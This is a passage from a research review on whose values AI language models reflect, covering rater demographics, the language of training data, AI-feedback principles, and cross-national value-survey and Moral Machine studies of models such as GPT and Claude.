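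A company could get full marks on that last indicator and still reveal little about whose judgements its model had learned. The index requires only the countries that supply at least a quarter of the workers, not the workers' education, age or religion. If OpenAI had reported its 2022 survey respondents by nationality under this rule, it would have named no countries, because none reached 25%. A company can also earn the point by saying that it does not know, which may often be true. According to CWA, an American communications workers' union, technology companies subcontract data work through long chains of suppliers and online platforms, and each link makes it harder for the developer to know who did the rating.

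There is no sign of a change in 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, reproduces the passage on crowd workers from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The passage says that workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" and promises fair pay and safe conditions "regardless of location", but it doesn't say how many workers there are or name any country.

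Journalists have reported a few details about raters. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which freelance software engineers compared code from two models and picked the better version, following guidelines from a contractor called Snorkel. It also reports that data-labelling companies have moved from general work towards tasks that need specialist knowledge. This shift probably makes raters even more educated on average, but it also means that much of their work now concerns subjects such as code, where a rater's culture should matter less than it does in advice about a sick mother.

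Users also rate answers, and they are a far more varied group than any company's contractors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that by January 2024, people in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback on ChatGPT. That figure does not show who actually gave feedback or how heavily OpenAI weighted it.

Academic researchers often don't collect the information either. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) recorded no demographic data on its Mechanical Turk raters and instead cited a 2018 estimate that 75% of the platform's workers were in the United States and 16% in India. A platform average is a poor guide to the raters on any one project. Anthropic, for example, used only Americans from the same platform. Two research datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, do record who each rater was, but they were built to study disagreement between raters and contain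 no information about who trained commercial models.

### The language of the training text

The best available clue to who wrote pretraining text is usually its language. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that about three quarters of the world's people were online in 2025, but fewer than a quarter of people in low-income countries. Web text represents the world's people even less evenly than internet access does. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, a little over 40% of pages are in English, which fewer than one person in five speaks. Hindi has more than half a billion speakers but accounts for well under 1% of pages.

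Developers have often made the imbalance much larger. OpenAI reported that 93% of the words in the training text of GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT, were English. Meta put English at about 90% for Llama 2 in 2023. These shares are roughly twice English's share of the archive, and the developers' own selection and filtering caused the difference, not unequal internet access. Newer models handle many more languages, but the leading companies seldom publish the proportions. Stanford CRFM records that Anthropic withheld them for Claude 4 and pointed to the model's scores on a multilingual test.

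Text for supervised fine-tuning can be narrower still. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, ran language-detection software over two open collections. UltraChat was 99.9% English, and only four of its nearly 1.5 million examples were in Korean. The collection used to train the Tülu model was 86.9% English, although its makers had meant to train on English alone. Most of the other languages came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The Tülu collection had only 71 examples in Bengali, one of the world's most widely spoken languages.

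A text's language is an imperfect guide to its writer's outlook. Indians, Nigerians and Filipinos write a great deal of English, and a text in Swahili may be translated from an American original. But people who write English online in countries where it is a second language tend to have more schooling than their neighbours, so a count by language probably understates how much of the text comes from educated people.

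### Non-Western raters and a WEIRD-like model

By nationality, OpenAI's 2022 raters resembled the world population more than the US population. Suppose the three Americans and one Canadian in the survey belong to group A in the job-offer example, and the other 14 respondents belong to group B. Group A then makes up 22% of the pool, compared with 15% of the target population. If the respondents in each group chose at their group's average rate, 31% of the pool would advise the woman to take the job, compared with 27.5% of the target population. Because that is still a minority, a model trained on this pool should recommend staying. Yet when researchers gave value surveys to OpenAI's models, the answers most resembled those of people in WEIRD countries.

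The puzzle is a little weaker than it sounds, because many of those tests used later models, whose raters OpenAI has not described, and 18 answers are weak evidence about even the first pool. Still, the only survey of the raters found three Americans, so it is hard to attribute the model's outlook to a surplus of American raters.

Pretraining is an obvious possible source of InstructGPT's WEIRD skew, since 93% of GPT-3's training text was English. That text could influence the assistant through the reward model, which was itself a small version of GPT-3 with further training. OpenAI also kept training the assistant to predict GPT-3's original text during preference optimization, because its scores on standard language tests fell otherwise. The raters' preferences should still have overwhelmed almost any leaning in the starting model, because Ouyang and colleagues set the penalty weight β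 at 0.02, which raises the raters' odds to the fiftieth power in the simple two-answer formula. But that formula doesn't include the effect of the continued training on GPT-3's text.

The raters also had few chances to express their values. About 1% of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model, or a few hundred, asked for a moral judgement, and about 8% asked for an opinion. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story about a bear at the beach. On family duty or religion, the reward model had to extrapolate from what it had learned in pretraining and from raters' preferences in stories and summaries. Forty Bangladeshi raters might not have changed the model's moral outlook much if they had mostly ranked summaries.

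When a question of values came up, OpenAI instructed raters to work out what the customer wanted and reward answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, it asked them which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. It also warned them against American assumptions, such as taking "football" to mean the American game. But a Filipino rater who follows these instructions is judging what counts as good customer service for someone who writes to OpenAI in English, and a conscientious rater will often set personal views aside. The customers weren't representative of humanity either, since OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

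Anthropic's instructions were looser, but they also described a particular kind of assistant: polite, modest about its knowledge and quick to recommend an expert. Instructions can also affect which authorities a model learns to trust. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports on a leaked list for workers at Surge AI, a contractor, who wrote prompts and answers for Claude. The approved sources named in the article are all American: Harvard, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the National Institutes of Health. The list also banned *The New York Times* and Stanford University, probably for copyright reasons, so it did not simply favor American institutions. Still, a worker in Manila using it would have drawn on American medicine and business news.

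The non-Western raters were also unlike most of their compatriots. Seventeen of the 19 people who answered OpenAI's survey had a university degree, seven of them a master's, and about three quarters were under 35. They worked online for a foreign company, on data that was at least 96% English. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) decline to adopt the term WEIRD fully for AI because its dimensions don't quite fit. They don't quite fit this pool either, whose members were educated but mostly not Western, and few of whom came from rich countries. In the job-offer example, the majority would favour taking the job if such raters chose that answer more than 44% of the time, instead of the 20% typical of group B. OpenAI never asked its raters about their values, so it is unknown whether degree-holders in Dhaka differ that much from the rest of Bangladesh.

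OpenAI's screening for agreement with its own staff is another possible cause. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, looking for agreement of about 75%. If moral questions were as rare in the ranking test as in the training data, an applicant could have disagreed with the staff on all of them and still passed. The test of sensitive speech is more likely to have removed people with unusual moral views, because it dealt directly with political, sexual and insulting material.

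OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without a screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. If screening had created an artificial consensus, the screened raters should have agreed more, so screening is a weak explanation for the whole pattern. However, the unscreened raters came through the same English-language channels and could have shared the same outlook for that reason. Anthropic did not select for agreement, and its raters matched the researchers only about 63% of the time. This might have been a useful comparison if the raters had not been mostly American.

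The records are consistent with an explanation in which pretraining and the developer's instructions mostly shaped the model's answers, while the raters' schooling reduced whatever difference their nationality might have made. They cannot show how much each factor contributed. Measuring that would require changing one factor while keeping the others fixed, and OpenAI changed them all together.

### From raters to written principles

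AI feedback has since replaced much of this human rating. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people still compared answers for helpfulness but a model judged which were less harmful. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, which the model first used to criticize and rewrite its own answers. The rewritten answers became examples for fine-tuning. A judging model then applied a principle to each pair of answers, and the researchers used its choices to train the reward model.

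Open developers also adopted AI feedback, often with GPT-4 as the judge. Ryan and colleagues note this for three of the four chat models they studied. By 2024, according to Wan and colleagues, several companies were telling the Foundation Model Transparency Index that they used no human labour to create training data. The developer of such a model would have no annotator demographics to report, even though people's outlooks still influence the model through the judge and its principles.

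Outsiders can inspect written principles more easily than the leanings of a rater pool. In 2023, Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude that drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic also told the judging model to prefer answers less likely to offend a non-Western audience. A critic who thinks a principle is parochial can quote it and propose another.

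But principles leave most of the decision to the judge. To follow the one about non-Western audiences, a model has to predict from its training text what people in Cairo or Jakarta would find offensive. If that text contains more American writing about Egypt than Egyptian writing, the model's predictions will reflect American ideas of what offends Egyptians, and its comparisons could be skewed even if the principle is sound.

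AI feedback also concentrates influence. The 20 workers who produced most of Anthropic's comparisons could disagree with one another, but a single judging model can make millions of comparisons with the same leanings in every one. If several developers use the same judging model, their assistants may come to resemble one another even though the companies share no raters, staff or pretraining text.

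To trace an assistant's outlook through this process, an outsider would need to know which models judged its answers, what those models were trained on, and who rated them. Anthropic does not disclose which models generate its synthetic data, and Stanford CRFM gave it no credit on that point for Claude 4. The people who wrote the principles are easier to identify, because most of them work at a handful of companies. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore call for a globally varied workforce to design AI systems as well as to supply the data.

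## Value surveys and thinking-style tests given to models

Researchers can study a model's outlook without knowing who trained it by giving it questions that people in many countries have already answered. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), including Henrich, began the best-known study of this kind, *Which Humans?*, because technical reports and psychology papers were comparing language models with "humans" and finding them similar without specifying which humans.

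### The people GPT resembled

Atari and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT the questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022. After cleaning, the human data contained 262 variables for 94,278 people in 65 nations. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers collected 1,000 answers per question, roughly the size of a national sample. They put all the variables on a common scale and grouped the nations by how similar their answers were. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

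The researchers then scored GPT's likeness to each nation by correlating the nation's average answers with GPT's across all the variables. For 49 of the nations, they could compare this score with the cultural distance from the United States that Muthukrishna and colleagues had calculated. The further a nation was from the United States culturally, the less its people answered like GPT (a correlation of −0.70). The relationship held when the researchers used ranks instead of raw figures and when they allowed for the similarity of neighbouring countries. Likeness to GPT was correlated even more strongly with income per person and the United Nations' index of human development (0.85 for both), and about as strongly with the share of people who use the internet (0.69) as with cultural distance.

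The −0.70 correlation between GPT's similarity to a country and that country's cultural distance from the United States is mostly a consequence of GPT's answers being close to Americans'. The cultural distances come from earlier waves of the same survey, so if GPT answered exactly as the average American does, its similarity to other countries would fall with their distance from the United States almost by definition. The measures of wealth and development come from outside the survey, which makes them better evidence of a general tilt towards rich countries.

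Because the survey covers attitudes, Atari and colleagues added a test of thinking style. In the triad task, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that are most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic thinking to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category, and holistic thinking to pair hair with shampoo, because they are used together. People from WEIRD populations are more likely to pair by category. GPT answered 20 triads in each of 1,100 runs, and its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The human data came from 31 populations, all of which took the test on a research website except the Mapuche, an indigenous people of South America. People who volunteer on such a website probably have more schooling than their compatriots, so the comparison may understate how much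 GPT's answers differ from those of most people in the poorer countries.

The last task concerned self-image. When psychologists ask people to complete sentences that begin "I am", those from WEIRD populations mostly list personal traits, while others more often mention relatives and social roles. The researchers asked GPT how "an average person" might complete ten such sentences, and its answers resembled those of WEIRD populations. The task tested how GPT predicts other people would describe themselves, rather than how it describes itself. The request was in English and named no country, so the answers may reflect an average English speaker.

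GPT also differed from WEIRD nations in some ways. Atari and colleagues used a principal components analysis, which finds the main dimensions along which nations' answers differ. GPT fell near WEIRD nations on the two largest dimensions but was an outlier among all human groups on the third and fourth. A model can be closer to WEIRD nations than to others and still be far from all of them. Suppose 60% of Americans and 30% of Pakistanis agree with a statement, and GPT agrees 98% of the time. GPT is closer to the Americans than to the Pakistanis, but it is 38 points from the Americans, who are only 30 points from the Pakistanis. Preference optimization with a weak penalty would produce answers like this. Another possible reason, which Atari and colleagues mention, is that companies train their models not to produce the hateful or dangerous text that some people produce.

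They consider the training text the most likely cause of GPT's WEIRD answers, but their design cannot identify the source. They compared one finished model with national averages, and each possible cause would produce the same result, because the people who write online in English, the people who rate answers for pay and the people who write OpenAI's guidelines are all well educated by world standards. The correlation with internet use doesn't single out the text either, since countries with more internet users are also richer, and raters need internet access as much as bloggers do.

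### Opinion polls, the cultural map and country prompts

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic built a larger test, GlobalOpinionQA, for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls and the rest from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability that one of Anthropic's models gave to each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The distance is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. On average, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

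This model was pretrained mostly on English text and its raters were mainly North American. Its written principles encouraged it to consider other perspectives, but they evidently did not outweigh these influences. Durmus and colleagues varied one factor, comparing versions of the model that had received different amounts of training on human feedback. To their surprise, they found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, which is evidence against the raters being the main source of the resemblance. But they report this only in a footnote, without figures, and in other model families agreement with American opinion rose after post-training.

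Even when the model leaned towards an American view, its answers could differ greatly from those of Americans. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%. In the polls, 41% of Americans chose the economy, as did 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians.

Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers became most similar to those of people in the named country, but sometimes caricatured them. About 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. By default, the model gave this option a probability of 0.8% and gave a higher probability to "depends on the situation". When it was asked how a Russian would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, with the explanation that Russians hold conservative views on sexuality. It put the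 chance of a Russian calling such sex acceptable at 0.5%, although 42% of Russians do.

Changing the language of the question worked much less well. When the researchers asked in Turkish whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, the model defended free speech. When they asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it said the government should be able to prevent such statements, which is what 57% of Turks think. Questions in Russian also left the model's answers closer to American, Canadian and European opinion than to Russian opinion. A user just writing in Turkish or Russian would therefore have got answers with much the same outlook as a user writing in English.

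In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested successive models from a single company, and by 2024 they had covered five versions from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They used ten survey questions that political scientists use to map the world's cultures on two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers told each model to answer as "an average human being", or used a similar phrase, and compared its position on the map with those of 107 countries and territories.

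All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. Every version leaned towards self-expression, while their positions on the secular axis moved back and forth. OpenAI introduced preference optimization only after GPT-3, but the GPT-3 version tested had already been fine-tuned on answers that people had written or rated highly, so raters may still have contributed to its lean towards self-expression. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback pushed GPT-3.5 towards secular values, though OpenAI has disclosed too little about its other changes for anyone to check.

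The researchers also told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance between its answers and the real ones from 2.42 to 1.57, with improvements in 71% of countries. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and Switzerland and Luxembourg showed similar increases. A company that added the user's country to every request would therefore have made the answers less accurate for some countries, even though the average improved.

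### Western, rich or democratic

A model could resemble WEIRD countries because they are Western, because they are rich, or because of some other trait they share. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, a 2025 paper for the Cognitive Science Society's conference, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues scored 64 countries and territories separately on each letter of the acronym. They used a yes-or-no classification for Western, average years of schooling, an index of industrial competitiveness, national income per person and a rating of political rights. They then compared each population's answers to 47 questions on social values with those of GPT-3.5 Instruct. This model was already old, but GPT-4 and its contemporaries refused more often and tended to put nearly all the probability on one option.

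A higher score on each of the five WEIRD measures, taken alone, went with a smaller gap between the model's answers and the population's. When Qi and colleagues put all five into one regression, only the Western and Rich scores still mattered, with coefficients of −0.32 and −0.47. These coefficients are not in comparable units, although the researchers concluded that wealth was the strongest predictor. The Rich coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in income. The Western coefficient gives half the difference between Western and other countries, because the researchers coded the two groups as +1 and −1. The full difference is 0.64, so being Western made more difference than being one standard deviation richer.

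Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, used nearly the same five scores but ranked them differently. They ordered countries by each score and by similarity to a model, then correlated the two orders. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.42 for Democratic, 0.28 for Western and 0.17 for Rich. They concluded that wealth does not clearly separate the countries a model resembles from those it does not, although Atari and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.85 with income. The studies used different questions and statistics, and only Qi and colleagues adjusted each score for the others. Rich countries also tend to be educated and democratic, so a sample of about 65 countries can support several rankings of the scores. Choosing raters based on any one ranking would be unwise.

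Qi and colleagues also tested whether pretraining text could explain the pattern. If it did, a country's presence on the internet should explain part of the model's similarity to that country. They tried the number of internet users, the share of the population online and a rating of internet freedom, which covers obstacles to access, censorship and violations of users' rights. Only internet freedom explained any of the link between the model's similarity to a country and that country's wealth or Westernness, and most of the link remained. This gives some support to the pretraining explanation, but the researchers point out that companies may also recruit raters mostly from countries with a free internet.

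When the model was told to answer as a person from each country, it did best for two groups. One contained Western countries and some Latin American ones, and the other Russia and the richer parts of East Asia. A company that compared only Americans with Japanese people could therefore have missed the populations the model represented worst.

### WEIRD values and human rights

Some answers common in WEIRD countries are also the ones human-rights law supports. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. Zhou and colleagues asked whether a less WEIRD model would therefore give more answers that conflict with human rights. They gave survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, the Chinese model Qwen and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers had trained on text in 46 languages.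 GPT-3.5's answers followed countries' WEIRD scores most closely and BLOOM's least closely, though BLOOM's still leaned towards WEIRD countries.

Three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, then judged every answer against each article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judges found it conflicted with an article. Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Their full results are less clear. The table lists the models from most to least WEIRD, by the average of their five correlations.

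| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

The "2% to 4%" gap is in percentage points and appears only in comparison with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, was level with Qwen there and had more violations than BLOOM under all three regional charters. Even in the first column, the models' ranking by violations only roughly matches their ranking by WEIRDness. A random ordering of five models would match at least as well about 12% of the time.

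The judging adds more doubt. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 answers by hand, with an expert to settle disagreements, and found the judges' verdicts right 91% of the time. If violations were about as common in that sample as in the whole set, a judge that never found any would have been right about 86% of the time. The 9% error rate is also larger than any gap between models in the first column. Some of the answers marked as violations would, if a Pakistani gave them to an interviewer, be reports of abuse rather than endorsements of it. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges marked this as a breach of political rights.

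Other examples are real endorsements of discrimination. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. GPT-3.5 agreed that men should be the ones to provide for the family, and that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Each such answer both moves a model away from WEIRD opinion and violates a human-rights article, so the two measures would be linked even if nothing else connected them. The models also differ in more than their outlook. GPT-4 was the most capable of the five and had extensive safety training, while BLOOM dates from 2022 and had nothing comparable. If some of BLOOM's answers were close to random, that alone would have made it look both less WEIRD and less respectful of rights.

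So the comparison does not establish that wider representation harms human rights. But the two do conflict on particular questions. For example, a model that reproduced Tajik opinion on wife-beating would give worse advice to Tajik women. A developer can settle such questions by principle. Recruiting fewer raters from poor countries would be a clumsy way to protect women's rights, because it would also leave out those raters' views on food, grief and family visits.

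### Invented people

Models may have learned to be careful with survey questions that ask for an opinion. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) used a less direct method. They showed five models the answers to a personality questionnaire, which had 24 yes-or-no items and nothing about nationality or background, and asked them to describe the person who had given those answers. The description had to include an age, a race, a religion, an occupation and a home. Each model invented 826 people, and the researchers repeated the exercise ten times.

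The people the models generated averaged about 30 years old, and most lived in large American cities and worked in fields such as technology, finance or design. None were Muslim or Jewish. GPT-4o and two Llama models made about 99% or more of their people white. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 62% of its people white and 35% Asian, but 99.9% of them agnostic. The smaller Llama model made every person male and three quarters of them Christian.

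"WEIRD" only partly describes these invented populations, which are much less varied than the population of the United States, where most of the invented people live. About three quarters of Americans are white, half are women and few call themselves agnostic. A model asked for one plausible person may supply nearly the same one each time, in which case 826 requests produce 826 near-copies. The absence of Muslims from a list of 826 people is therefore weak evidence about how many Muslims rated the model's answers.

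GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires while playing people modelled on a real sample with an average age of about 19. Its answers may have contained hints of a particular kind of person, which all five models then picked up. The exercise is also weak evidence about opinions, because a model could imagine a young designer in Chicago by default and still give good advice to a farmer in Punjab.

### Models from 2026

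In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) revisited the outlier finding with 106 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They converted the answers of the models and about 95,000 survey respondents into scores on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart on their measure, and most models were further than that from even the most similar country. Differences in average answers accounted for about 92% of the gap, measured in squared distance. Many models also varied less in their answers than the people of any country.

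This suggests the outlier result was not limited to one early GPT model. Its size is harder to judge, because the models answered in 625 designed scenarios that survey respondents never saw, and those scenarios may have changed the models' answers. The models also differed from one another. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61 from the world's average respondent, GPT-5 was 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to both pretraining text and human feedback, without separating their effects.

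Country prompts now work much better than they did for GPT-4o. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four models on the ten questions Tao and colleagues used, with survey data from 40 countries. Each model estimated how a population's answers would divide among the options, first for "a population of adults" and then for a named country. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and real positions on the paper's version of the map, where a typical country is 0.40 from the centre. The last column gives the tilt that remained on the axis from survival to self-expression values after the country was named.

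| Model | No country named | Country named | Tilt towards self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | +0.12 |

When the prompt named no country, all four models did worse than a guess that put every country at the centre of the map. Naming the country removed about two thirds of the error, compared with about a third when Tao and colleagues tested GPT-4o. Some of the improvement may come from the form of the question, since Tao and colleagues asked the model to answer as one average person rather than estimate how a whole population would divide.

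Three of the four models still lean towards self-expression, most strongly Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company. A developer's home country evidently does not determine which values its model expresses. The errors also do not simply grow with distance from the West. The models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09, and Thailand least accurately, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Qi and colleagues had found East Asia fairly well represented in GPT-3.5 Instruct, so the ranking of poorly represented regions can change with the model and the method.

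These results weaken the explanation that models default to WEIRD answers because they know too little about other populations. A model that can place Iran to within 0.09 was trained on enough text about Iranians to predict their average answers, although it may only be recalling the survey's published results. It is still unclear whether pretraining or the raters shaped the answers it gives when the prompt names no country.

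Most users mention at most where they live and do not ask for a forecast of national opinion. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether mentioning a user's country changes a model's answers. They used 101 survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries, to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. In separate conditions, they told the model that the user was from a given country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

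Prediction worked best for three of the four models, and the three conditions worked about equally well for Claude. With GPT-5.4, prediction closed 21% of the gap between the model's usual answer and the country's opinion, while mentioning the user's country closed 2%. Changing only the language made the match slightly worse for every model except Gemini. The gains look small partly because the researchers compared one answer from the model with the full spread of a country's answers, which no single answer can match. The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, where national differences are well known. The models still did poorly on trust in institutions and on democracy.

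If the woman with the job offer abroad and the sick mother told one of these models that she lived in Cairo, its outlook would probably change very little. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should change. Country averages don't show what she believes, so a chatbot that assumed she shared the majority's view of family duty would be stereotyping her.

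## Moral dilemmas and moral questionnaires given to models

Moral psychologists have two tests with enough human data from enough countries to serve as a standard for language models. In one, people decide who should die in a car accident. In the other, they rate how well moral statements describe them.

### The human data

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, including Henrich, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through an online game in which visitors chose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The dilemmas contrasted humans with pets, larger groups with smaller ones, young with old, women with men, fit with unfit, high status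 with low, pedestrians with passengers, legal crossing with jaywalking, and staying on course with swerving.

For each contrast, the researchers subtracted the probability that people spared one side from the probability that they spared the other. The difference for age was 0.49, which means people spared the young about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups were comparably strong.

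The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. People in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, gave less weight to youth and status. People in the Southern cluster, which consists mainly of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, more strongly favoured women, the young and the fit. People in individualistic countries cared more about saving the larger group. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces country scores that run from 0 for the weakest national preference to 1 for the strongest. The United States scores 0.68 for saving more lives, and Japan scores 0.00.

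The difference between a country's answers in the game and those of the United States correlated only loosely (0.49) with its cultural distance from the United States. The players were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues say they probably resemble internet users interested in driverless cars. One country supplied 448,125 respondents and others barely a hundred, so the pooled "human" average leans towards the countries with the most respondents.

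For the second test, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) used data from 25 populations to develop the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire has 36 statements, six each on care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One purity statement is "I admire people who keep their virginity until marriage." People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The main comparison covered 3,902 people in 19 nations.

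Average purity scores ranged from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt, and purity had the strongest correlation with cultural distance from the United States (0.43). The researchers advise caution with the purity results because people in different countries interpret some purity statements differently. The method of comparison can also matter, as it does for care. Egyptians rated care higher than New Zealanders did (4.38 against 3.84), but it was only 0.20 above the Egyptians' average for all six foundations, compared with 0.62 above the New Zealanders'. A model that rates care very highly could therefore resemble Egyptians on raw scores and New Zealanders on scores relative to the overall average.

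### Models in the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) described the accidents in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models, each of which judged between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas. The table gives approximate scores for people and two of OpenAI's models. A negative score means a preference for the other side.

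| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 to 0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal crossing over jaywalking | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Ahmad and Takemoto combined all nine contrasts into one distance from the human average. The closest version of GPT-4 was 0.6 away, equivalent to a gap of 0.2 on every contrast. The median for commercial models was 0.9, and two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 were about 2.0 away. Larger open models tended to be closer to the human average, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. One release of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians by 0.7, and a later release favoured pedestrians by the same amount. A change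 in Google's raters is unlikely to explain this reversal.

Both studies used the worldwide average, so neither can show which country a model most resembles. Takemoto suggests that Western training text may explain why models put so much weight on saving more lives, since people in individualistic countries do the same. Other contrasts don't fit this explanation. For example, GPT-4o's preference for the young was only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people, and a weak preference is typical of the Eastern cluster.

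The preference for unfit people is even harder to trace to any population. Awad and colleagues divided respondents by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and no subgroup reversed any of the nine preferences. Claude 3 Opus went further than the GPT models, favouring the less fit by about 0.5 and people of low status by 0.3. Training against discrimination seems a more likely source of these answers than Western writing or the raters' private intuitions.

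The models' strong preferences match the value surveys, where their answers were often more lopsided than any country's. A score of 0.9 means that GPT-4 spared humans over pets at least 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for people. The 80% combines the answers of people who disagree, so one person who always saved the humans would look just as extreme as GPT-4. But users who consult the same model will all get answers that reflect the same preferences.

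*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose which patient should receive a transplant, with a coin flip as one of the options. When patients had closely balanced claims, people often declined to decide between them, but the models almost never did.

### Dilemmas in 107 languages

For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 460 dilemmas based on six of the Moral Machine's contrasts, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models. The researchers compared the models' answers in each language with those of people in countries where it is spoken. Their misalignment score runs from 0 to 2.45, and a score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points on each contrast. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6.

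GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it nearly always took the same side of a contrast. For example, it spared humans over animals every time. But the researchers had set the models to give their single most likely answer, which probably accounts for some of this rigidity.

In the value surveys, models most resembled people in rich countries. But Jin and colleagues found no strong link between a country's development and how well the models matched its people. For most models, the number of speakers a language has made no difference either. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a misalignment score of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

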